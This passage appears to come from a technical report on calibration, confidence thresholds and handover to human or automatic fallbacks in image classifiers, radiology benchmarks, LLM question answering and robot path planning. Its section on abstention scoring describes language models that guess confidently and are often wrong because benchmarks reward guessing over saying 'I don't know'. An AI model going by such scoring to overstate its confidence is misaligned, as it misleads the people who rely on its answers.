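| 80% | 200 | 40 | 90% | 5.0% | 85.0% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

With a threshold of 95%, the system acts on 700 images and is wrong on 10. It hands over 300, of which 90 are errors and 210 are needless handovers. Raising the threshold to 99% would prevent 8 more errors but add 192 needless handovers, or 24 for each error prevented. Above 99%, the system would never act, so its remaining error rate would be zero. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such a system as very safe but very ineffective, so they want requirements to limit both rates.

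Plotting the last column against the share kept gives the error-coverage curve, which some papers call the risk-coverage curve. The area under it is a common summary, and lower is better. Here the area is about 0.019. It would be 0.10 if confidence were unrelated to errors, and 0.005 if all 100 errors had the lowest confidence. Like ECE, the area averages over thresholds nobody will use, so the curve near the intended threshold is more informative.

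The remaining error rate and the error rate among kept cases can rank two subjects differently. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. At a probability of 90% or more, JEV was wrong on 3.9% of 848 biology answers and 7.5% of 550 cybersecurity answers. Divided by all 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, those errors give remaining error rates of 2.6% and 2.1%. Cybersecurity has the lower remaining error rate only because a system with that threshold would hand over 72% of the cybersecurity questions. The 7.5% is the relevant figure for someone who receives one of the cybersecurity answers, and the 2.1% is relevant for an engineer estimating accidents per thousand inputs.

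### Why ranking comes first

The last four columns of the table depend only on which images are above the threshold. If the classifier had stated 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% for the same four groups, its calibration would be far worse, with an ECE of 0.29 instead of 0.005. But an engineer who lowered the threshold from 95% to 60% would get the same 700 images with the same 10 errors.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still give no basis for choosing which cases to hand over. If it states 90% confidence for every image and is right on 90% of them, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But its errors and correct answers have the same confidence, so no threshold can separate them. The engineer can only let the system act on every image, with an error rate of 10%, or hand them all over.

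JEV's results show a milder version of this. It correctly answered about 62% of a set of biological sequence questions and 63% of the cybersecurity questions. Its ECE was nearly three times as high on the sequence questions (0.093 against 0.033), yet its confidence separated right from wrong answers better there, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.774. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares withheld the least confident 40% of answers, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5% for sequences and 78.9% for cybersecurity. All the sequence answers with confidence of 90% or above were correct, although the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. Choosing between the two uses by ECE would have favored cybersecurity, where JEV made more high-confidence errors.

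### The 2020 traffic-sign benchmark and what followed

Henne and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on three common image datasets. The two best were deep ensembles, which train several networks separately and combine their predictions, and learned confidence, which gives a network an extra output that estimates its confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues report that some of the methods reached a remaining accuracy rate above 80% with a remaining error rate below 0.1% on German traffic signs.

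Learned confidence values were usually lower than those from deep ensembles, but the two methods had similar trade-offs between error and accuracy. The threshold that separated right from wrong answers was about 0.7 for learned confidence and about 0.9 for deep ensembles. These results from real networks support the argument about ranking.

The result is a useful historical marker but weak evidence about driving. Bloomfield and colleagues call the dataset limited and say the figures would have to improve significantly before a system counted as sufficiently safe and effective. A car that reads 100 signs an hour would make a confident error about every ten hours at a rate of 0.1% per sign. The images are also less varied than their number suggests. According to *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), which uses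 the same data, the 39,209 training images come from 1,307 series, each showing one physical sign as the car approaches. A classifier that confidently misreads a sign in one image may well do so in most of that sign's series, so the rate per image can't be treated as the rate per sign.

Later comparisons have not found one method that works best everywhere. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* (2025) compares four methods for object detectors on six datasets with eight metrics, and the simplest performed best. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) ranks methods for withholding uncertain cases by the area under the error-coverage curve. On 15 synthetic datasets, its new method had an average rank of 2.47, compared with 4.47 for entropy (how widely a model spreads its probabilities) and 5.27 for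 withholding cases at random. Its lead over an older method, self-consistency (3.23), was not statistically significant. An engineer would do better to compare a few methods on the product's own data than to adopt the winner of a published benchmark.

### When the threshold is a probability

Engineers with labelled data can move the confidence threshold until the remaining error rate is low enough, whether or not the confidence scores are calibrated. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a requirement should set a maximum remaining error rate and a minimum remaining accuracy rate instead of a confidence threshold, and that developers should find a suitable threshold each time they train or retrain the model.

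Calibration matters again when someone sets the threshold as a probability. Suppose a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a handover, and the fallback makes no mistakes. Acting is then better if the chance of error is below 1 in 50, so the threshold should be 98%. With the confidences in the table, the system acts on 500 images, makes 2 errors and hands over another 500 images. The total harm equals that of 2 × 50 + 500 = 600 handovers.

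An overconfident classifier with the same ranking might assign confidences of 99.9%, 99.5%, 99% and 80% to the four groups. Under the same 98% rule, the system would act on 900 images and make 50 errors, for a cost of 2,600. With the underconfident version, whose highest confidence is 70%, the system would hand over every image, for a cost of 1,000. Tuning the threshold on data would have given all three classifiers the same result.

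This mistake is easy to make, because a field named "confidence" may not contain a probability. JEV returns one that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found to be a rescaled version of its top probability p,

confidence field = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of options. If JEV gives 50% to the best of four options, the field shows 0.33. Measured against this field, JEV's ECE is 0.091 instead of 0.034, while the AUROC barely changes. A developer who asks for 0.9 in the field is in fact asking for a probability of 92.5% with four options and 95% with two, and will get more handovers than planned.

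A threshold tuned on one dataset may fail on another. When its confidence was 90% or higher, JEV was wrong on 3.9% of biology answers but 38.1% of answers about the scientific literature. The second figure comes from 21 answers, so the true rate could be from about 21% to 59%, but even the low end is more than five times the biology figure.

### Scoring that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

A language model can hand over a question by saying that it doesn't know, but the usual benchmarks discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

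IBM describes how researchers compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test that allows "I don't know" as an answer. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than a smaller GPT-5 model, but it guessed much more and gave wrong answers 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined more questions and made fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. This is the ratio of harms that sets the treatment threshold for patients, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points at 0.9.

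Applied to the 1,000 traffic signs, a penalty of 9 gives these scores:

- answering everything: 900 − 9 × 100 = 0
- answering from 80% confidence: 850 − 9 × 50 = 400
- answering from 95%: 690 − 9 × 10 = 600
- answering from 99%: 498 − 9 × 2 = 480

Of the four policies, answering every case would rank first on ordinary accuracy, but it ranks last once the penalty is applied. With the penalty, the best policy is to answer only the two groups whose confidence is above 90%.

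Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for every stated threshold t, it answers exactly when its chance of being right is above t. Testers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally bad. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds because they think it impractical for a general benchmark to base the penalty on real harm, which varies with the application and its users. The maker of a single product has less reason to accept arbitrary thresholds, because it can work from the product's hazard statements.

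Developers can use the same idea in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, so answering is again worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose the model states a confidence and answers whenever that confidence is at least t. Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, its reward is then one point for being right minus the Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained models with a reward of this form and found that calibration improved, whereas rewards based only on right and wrong made it worse.

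### RadLE 2.0

Radiology offers a large test of whether models leave a diagnosis to someone else when they should. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 50 difficult scans built by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The exam measured accuracy, on which radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Two months later, the team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model had scored 51%.

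The second version, from July 2026, also scores confidence. It tested 16 models on 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 or says "I don't know". A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who always claimed full confidence would need to get 75% of the cases right to match the radiologists and 69% to match Claude Fable 5.

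Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the models, nearly matching the radiologists, but it did not get the best main score. Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight and medical models did particularly badly because they attempted almost every case and were often wrong at medium or high confidence.

The scoring is lenient for a safety test because an error loses only as much as a right answer gains. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. If the lower confidence levels also have equal gains and losses, the best strategy is to claim the highest level whenever that chance is above 50%. A model that is 60% sure and says so would then score lower, on average, than an equally sure model that claims certainty. A hospital that considers the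 harm of a missed cancer nine times as large as the benefit of a referral would need a threshold of 90%, and the models could rank differently at that threshold.

RadLE 2.0 has a separate handover index, on which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best. The index combines the reliability of the answers a model gives alone, the share of cases it handles alone, and its success in passing uncertain cases to specialists. In the traffic-sign example with a threshold of 95%, one could measure reliability as 98.6% (690 of 700 answers correct), the share handled alone as 70%, and handover success as 90% (90 of the 100 errors handed over). Any single index has to weight these three measures, and the right weights depend on how many specialists a hospital has. The CRASH Lab has announced a full paper on the test, with an analysis of costs and types of error.

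Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* penalizes needless handovers. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for escalating a harmless one. If we ignore a smaller penalty for naming the wrong danger, a model should therefore escalate when the chance of a serious condition is above 1 in 8. A score of 0 corresponds to escalating every patient with the same warning of a heart attack, so a model with a negative score does worse than that rule.

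### Whether the fallback is safe

The remaining error rate counts every handover as harmless. Bloomfield and colleagues say openly that the measure assumes a safe backup, for example a vehicle that slows down and stops. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, stopping is itself a hazard. For a fallback that gives its own answer, the number that matters is

total error rate = remaining error rate + (share handed over × fallback's error rate on those cases).

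The fallback receives the difficult cases, so its performance on them matters. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"; Gueta, 2026) reports on an Israeli study of people who read X-rays professionally. On hard cases they were right only about 37% of the time, while their confidence stayed very high.

Suppose the traffic-sign system hands over the 100 images with 50% confidence, and the people who receive them get 37 right. They make 63 errors, where the classifier would have made 50. The remaining error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the total error rate rises from 10% to 11.3%. This is a pessimistic case, because images that are hard for a classifier may be easy for a person. But radiologists' average accuracy doesn't show how well they do on the cases a model hands over, so testers have to measure the fallback on those cases.

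People may also get worse at the task if the model normally does it for them. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. An observational study can't rule out other causes, but a drop of that size would matter if the error rate of the human fallback was measured before the AI was introduced.

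Staff capacity can limit the threshold, regardless of what safety requires. If the staff have time for only 100 of every 1,000 images, the system in the example has to act whenever its confidence is 80% or higher, and the remaining error rate is 5% whether or not that is acceptable. Better calibration wouldn't lower that rate, so the engineers would need more staff or a model whose confidence scores better separate its errors from its correct answers.

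An automatic fallback is cheaper than human review. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares took the cybersecurity questions JEV was least certain about, asked them again with the options in a different order, and averaged the probabilities. Doing this for 40% of the questions raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0%, nearly as much as doing it for all of them. But a fallback that shares the model's weaknesses will repeat many of its mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, would raise both to 0.991. They warn that the gain shrinks when rain or a gap in the training data affects all the sensors at once.

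A fallback helps only if something triggers it. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models a blank image, no image or an unrelated photo in place of a mammogram, along with the option "none of the above". InternVL and Qwen chose that option much more often under all three conditions, in 75% to 100% of cases when asked how suspicious the mammogram was. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma hardly ever did. Simple software can detect a missing or blank file before the model runs, so this handover should not depend on the model's confidence.

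## When people rely on a model's confidence

The fallbacks in the last section start automatically when a model's confidence is too low. In many products, a person makes that choice instead. A radiologist might see the software's finding with "85%" beside it, then accept or override it. This can go wrong in three ways:

- **Over-reliance:** the output is wrong but looks sure, so the person accepts it. For example, a radiologist sends a patient with a tumour home because the software showed "benign, 97%".
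- **Under-reliance:** the output is right but looks unsure, so the person overrides it. For example, the radiologist dismisses a real tumour that the software marked at 55%.
- **Alarm fatigue:** after many false alarms, the person stops responding to alarms in general, including true ones.

A single wrong number can cause over-reliance or under-reliance, whereas alarm fatigue builds up over many cases.

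### Why people may cede control

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argue that people who monitor a model need to know when to trust it and when to override it. If they can't tell, they may defer to it too readily and give up too much control. Hendrycks and colleagues want better calibration because it would give monitors a clearer idea of what the model can handle.

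Simple arithmetic suggests why people might defer to a model instead of constantly overriding it. Suppose a person is right in 65% of cases and a model in 70%. If the person can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all. The case for this policy gets stronger as the model gets more accurate, but a person who accepts every answer is no longer a check on the model.

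### Three versions of the same AI

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of changing only an AI's displayed confidence. They asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, with 42 people in each group. After 10 practice photos without feedback, each person judged 30 more.

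The published rates imply these results per 100 photos:

| AI's average confidence | Switches to a correct suggestion | Switches to a wrong suggestion | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 12 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 19 | 8 | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 19 | 12 | 7.2 |

The overconfident AI led participants to rely on it too much, and the underconfident one led them to rely on it too little. In both cases, participants lost about 40% of the benefit of having an AI, or slightly more. The differences in accuracy gain were 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as medium-sized.

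The AI in the middle row had only mean calibration, because the researchers matched its average confidence to its overall accuracy. The experiment therefore measured the effect of moving average confidence by 10 points, but did not test whether people benefit from confidence that matches accuracy at every level.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

After the practice photos, Li and colleagues asked participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, which is no better than guessing among three options. Most thought the AI was well calibrated.

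In a second experiment with 126 people, the researchers told participants at the start which kind of AI they had and gave them feedback on the practice photos. About three quarters then identified the miscalibration correctly. With the overconfident AI, switches to a wrong suggestion fell from 12 to 9 per 100 photos, but switches to a correct one also fell, from 19 to 14. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without a warning. Warnings about the underconfident AI didn't significantly help either.

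Participants who received these warnings trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. The wording may have contributed, because it illustrated overconfidence with an AI whose stated confidence is 90% but whose answers are right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A warning that gave the true size of the error might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

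Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn from experience to correct for bias in an AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether it was. Between the first and last ten trials, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. With an unbiased AI it rose from 62% to 86%, so by the end the bias made almost no difference. Participants had much more trouble with an AI whose high confidence meant that it was probably wrong. Their accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern well.

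The conditions favoured learning. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time, and participants had no other information to distract them. By contrast, a radiologist may not find out for weeks, or ever, whether a scan showed cancer. Developers therefore shouldn't count on users to correct for miscalibrated confidence scores unless feedback is fast and frequent.

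### How people read percentages and words

People may not take even a well-calibrated percentage at face value. Li and Steyvers fitted a curve to participants' judgements to estimate how they read the AI's confidence before any feedback. On average, participants treated 50% as about 65% and 10% as about 29%, but read 90% almost correctly.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model's predictions changes people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided on loans using predicted repayment rates. Recalibration cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's decisions followed the calibrated predictions about as closely as the uncalibrated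 ones.

The researchers then adjusted the calibrated numbers using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. In this theory, a person treats a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, which the researchers took from an earlier survey, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. They therefore displayed numbers closer to 0% and 100%, so that the perceived probability would match the calibrated one. In both experiments, people's decisions followed these adjusted numbers more closely than the calibrated ones, while their ratings of trust in the model hardly changed.

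This is weak support for adjusting a safety display, because Nizri and colleagues measured only whether people followed a forecast more closely, not whether they made better decisions. A displayed 50% also counts as 46% on one curve and 65% on the other, so a correction that suits one task could mislead people in another.

Some people give a model's confidence little weight. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions in teams with AI, reports that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one radiologist said they were mainly interested in the heatmap and that the confidence level mattered "only a little".

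Words are less precise than percentages. Suppose one doctor takes "likely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, and both treat patients whose risk is above 75%. The same report will lead them to opposite decisions, however well the model is calibrated.

### What readers infer from a language model's answer

Chatbots often give an answer and an explanation without a numerical confidence level, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the models' internal probabilities with readers' estimates of the chance that each answer was right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

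Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations left out.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. The shortest responses had a median of 9 words and contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long ones had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers' AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.57 with the shortest responses and 0.54 with the long ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly found that explanations raised people's confidence while accuracy went from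 49.8% to 48.8%.

Readers were least confident in an answer worded with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure" and most confident with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a reanalysis of existing responses, the effect of matching wording to confidence still needs a direct test.

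Better judgement of the models did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants could sometimes tell that the model was probably wrong but didn't know enough to correct it.

This limits how much calibration can help with the problem Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A person who knows when to distrust a model also needs a better option, such as asking a specialist. The models in this study are old, so the exact gaps won't apply to current ones. The effect of length may last longer because it depends on how people read.

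### Evidence from clinics

In several medical studies, AI made clinicians more confident whether or not they were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* reports a study in which students, dentists and dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay. With AI, they became more confident in both their correct and incorrect assessments. Among students and general dentists, confidence also differed less between correct and incorrect assessments, which made it a poorer guide to whether they were right.

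In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, mostly upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from a second look.

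Wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on diagnosing and treating hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, although the confidence intervals overlap. Accuracy recovered when the system hid predictions likely to be unreliable. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and their confidence did not reflect whether the AI was right.

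Explanations can add to the problem. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own view.

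Few clinical studies vary the displayed uncertainty. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* is an exception, in which nine physicians made 270 evaluations of AI-drawn outlines on scans. With an uncertainty display, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Both changes would also occur if the display made physicians complacent, so a safety case would need to show that they still caught the AI's errors.

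### When a calibrated display doesn't help

A display of a model's confidence can be accurate about the model and still mislead people about their own ability. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with feedback, then with predictions from a network that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without AI. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

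Only the group with the cautious display became better calibrated. Their squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, equivalent to a typical gap shrinking from about 25 points to 20. Accuracy rose by roughly 3 to 4 points in all three groups. The cautious display probably improved calibration because a calibrated network with 94% accuracy is nearly certain most of the time, and novices who are right about 70% of the time shouldn't be. The paper warns against secretly misreporting confidence and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available.

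Working with an AI can also change people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measured self-confidence over 40 joint decisions. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's average confidence, which made most of them less well calibrated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions depended more on the AI's stated certainty than on whether its advice was correct.

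A calibrated probability can also be hard to combine with what a person already knows. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of cancer, and 60 of them have it. The doctor sees a worrying shadow on the scans of 50 of these patients, but the shadow is usually harmless. If 25 of those 50 have cancer and 35 of the other 50 do, the doctor is more worried about the patients who are less likely to have it.

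Researchers call a model's confidence and a person's confidence aligned if the true risk never falls as either rises. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) explains that the degree of alignment limits how useful the AI's advice can be. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment lets people learn more efficiently how best to use the advice. Testing for alignment requires a record of the person's own confidence in each case, which an ordinary calibration test does not collect.

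### Alarm fatigue

Hendrycks and colleagues want anomaly detectors to catch most hazards with few false alarms, because frequent ones lead to alarm fatigue. Calibration does not prevent this, because even if the stated risks are right, most alarms can be false when the threshold is low. The number of alarms may then exhaust staff, as could happen with Epic's sepsis alerts.

A more sensitive alarm can help fewer people. Suppose an alarm detects 60 of 100 sepsis cases and nurses respond to 90% of alerts, so 54 patients get early treatment. The hospital lowers the threshold and the alarm now detects 80 cases, but false alerts multiply and nurses respond to only 60% of all alerts. Only 48 patients now get early treatment. A test of the model alone would show the increase in detected cases but not the drop in early treatment.

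The experiments on displayed confidence suggest how such distrust might develop. In Li and Steyvers' overconfident condition, people adjusted their general trust more strongly after an error than after a correct answer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people warned that the AI was overconfident rejected more of its correct suggestions. Neither experiment involved alarms, so a hospital would have to measure how its staff's response rate changes as alerts accumulate.

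### Measuring the person and the model together

A calibration score compares the model's numbers with outcomes, so it can't show how people interpret those numbers or what they do next. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for what they want to measure instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records four outcomes:

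| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (under-reliance) |
| AI is wrong | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective override |

The rate of agreement with the AI is a poor substitute for these counts. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Two doctors each override 10 of its answers, so both agree with it 90% of the time. One overrides the 10 wrong answers and ends up with 100% accuracy, while the other overrides 10 right answers and ends up with 80%.

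Final accuracy is more useful but can hide new errors. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The net gain of 2.6 percentage points does not show the errors that residents would have avoided without AI.

Testers should also compare the human-AI team with the model alone. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* reports an AUROC of 0.830 for radiologists, 0.840 for radiologists with AI and 0.859 for the AI alone. Software that combined the radiologists' and the AI's assessments reached 0.884. Radiologists using the AI improved by only 0.010, compared with 0.054 for the software combination.

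When a missed case and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, testers can calculate net benefit from the person's final decisions instead of the model's output.

Over-reliance is hard to measure when a model is accurate, because a model that is right 94% of the time gives a tester only about 6 wrong outputs per 100 cases. Experiments avoid this by using less accurate AI, which was wrong on 30% of the city photos and half of Li and Steyvers' trials. But people who see errors that often may stay more alert than a radiologist who sees one a week, so laboratory rates of over-reliance could be too low. A hospital could check this by occasionally adding old scans with known wrong outputs to the normal workload, as long as the results never reach a patient's record.

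## When a planner or controller relies on predicted uncertainty

A robot's planning software uses a confidence value as it is, whereas a doctor can overrule one that looks wrong. Several other programs have usually processed the value before the planner receives it, and an error at any stage can change the robot's path.

### From a detection score to a path

Suppose a delivery robot is about to pass a person on a pavement. Its software works in four steps:

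1. A detector gives each camera frame a score for the presence of a person.
2. A tracker combines the detections from successive frames into an estimate of the person's position and speed, with a standard deviation for each.
3. A predictor projects this motion two seconds ahead and draws a region that should contain the person with a probability of 90%.
4. A planner chooses a path that stays outside the region.

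If the detection score is too low, as it was for the pedestrian at dusk, the tracker discards the detection and the planner has no region to avoid.

The tracker can also be too sure of itself. With each new measurement, it moves its estimate by a fraction K of the difference between the measured and the expected position:

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the expected position and R is the variance of the measurement. If both have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, K is 0.5, and a sudden sidestep of 0.4 metres moves the estimate by 0.2 metres in one frame. If the tracker puts the first standard deviation at 0.1 metres, K falls to 0.1 and the estimate moves by only 0.04 metres.

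In the prediction step, uncertainty about speed turns into uncertainty about position. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres for the person's sideways position and 0.14 metres per second for their sideways speed, the standard deviation of their position after two seconds is √(0.1² + (2 × 0.14)²), or about 0.30 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% region extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.49 metres, to each side.

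The table shows what happens if the robot has 0.8 metres to spare and its path follows the edge of the region.

| Assumed uncertainty in sideways speed | Region extends to each side | Person inside the region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 m | 42% | Contact in 29% of passes |
| 0.14 m/s (correct) | 0.49 m | 90% | Contact in 5% of passes |
| 0.30 m/s | 1.00 m | 99.9% | The robot cannot pass |

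Regions that are too large can block a robot, but they are a worse problem for a car, which may brake for people who are only walking along the pavement while traffic follows close behind.

The correct region still allows contact in 1 of 20 passes, because the 90% level was too low. A correct 99.9% region would extend 0.98 metres to each side, and the robot could not pass. Better calibration can't solve this. The engineers would need a more accurate prediction, or a robot that waits until it is closer so that it predicts less far ahead.

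### Coverage and region size

The coverage of a region is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside it, and its size is its length, area or volume. Either figure can mislead on its own. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, point out that a region containing every possible state meets any coverage requirement but is useless for planning. A tiny region looks precise but may rarely contain the true value.

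Test reports therefore need to include both coverage and region size. Comparing sizes is fair only between methods that reach the required coverage. Coverage far above the target usually means the regions are larger than necessary.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the region's size from recorded errors. The common "split" version works with any prediction model:

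1. Fix the model and collect n cases that were not used to build it.
2. Compute the model's error in each case, for example the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the errors and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use this error as the radius of the region around every new prediction.

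With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error.

This works if the 99 old errors and the error of the next case are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is within the radius if it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. In general, the region contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α.

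The argument does not require a normal distribution or an accurate model. A poor model gets a large radius. But a strict guarantee needs many cases, because the rank cannot exceed n. 90% coverage requires at least 9 cases, and 99.9% requires at least 999. With fewer, the method can guarantee only an infinite region.

Engineers can also divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation for that case. The regions are then larger where the predicted uncertainty is higher, and the conformal step multiplies all the predicted standard deviations by the same factor. For the tracker that ignored speed, this factor would be about 4.9, which would give the correct standard deviation of 0.49 metres.

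### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over cases, so coverage for the person in front of the robot now may be higher or lower. It is also an average over the sets of recorded cases that the engineers might have collected. With a single set of 99 cases, the real coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 cases by about 1 point.

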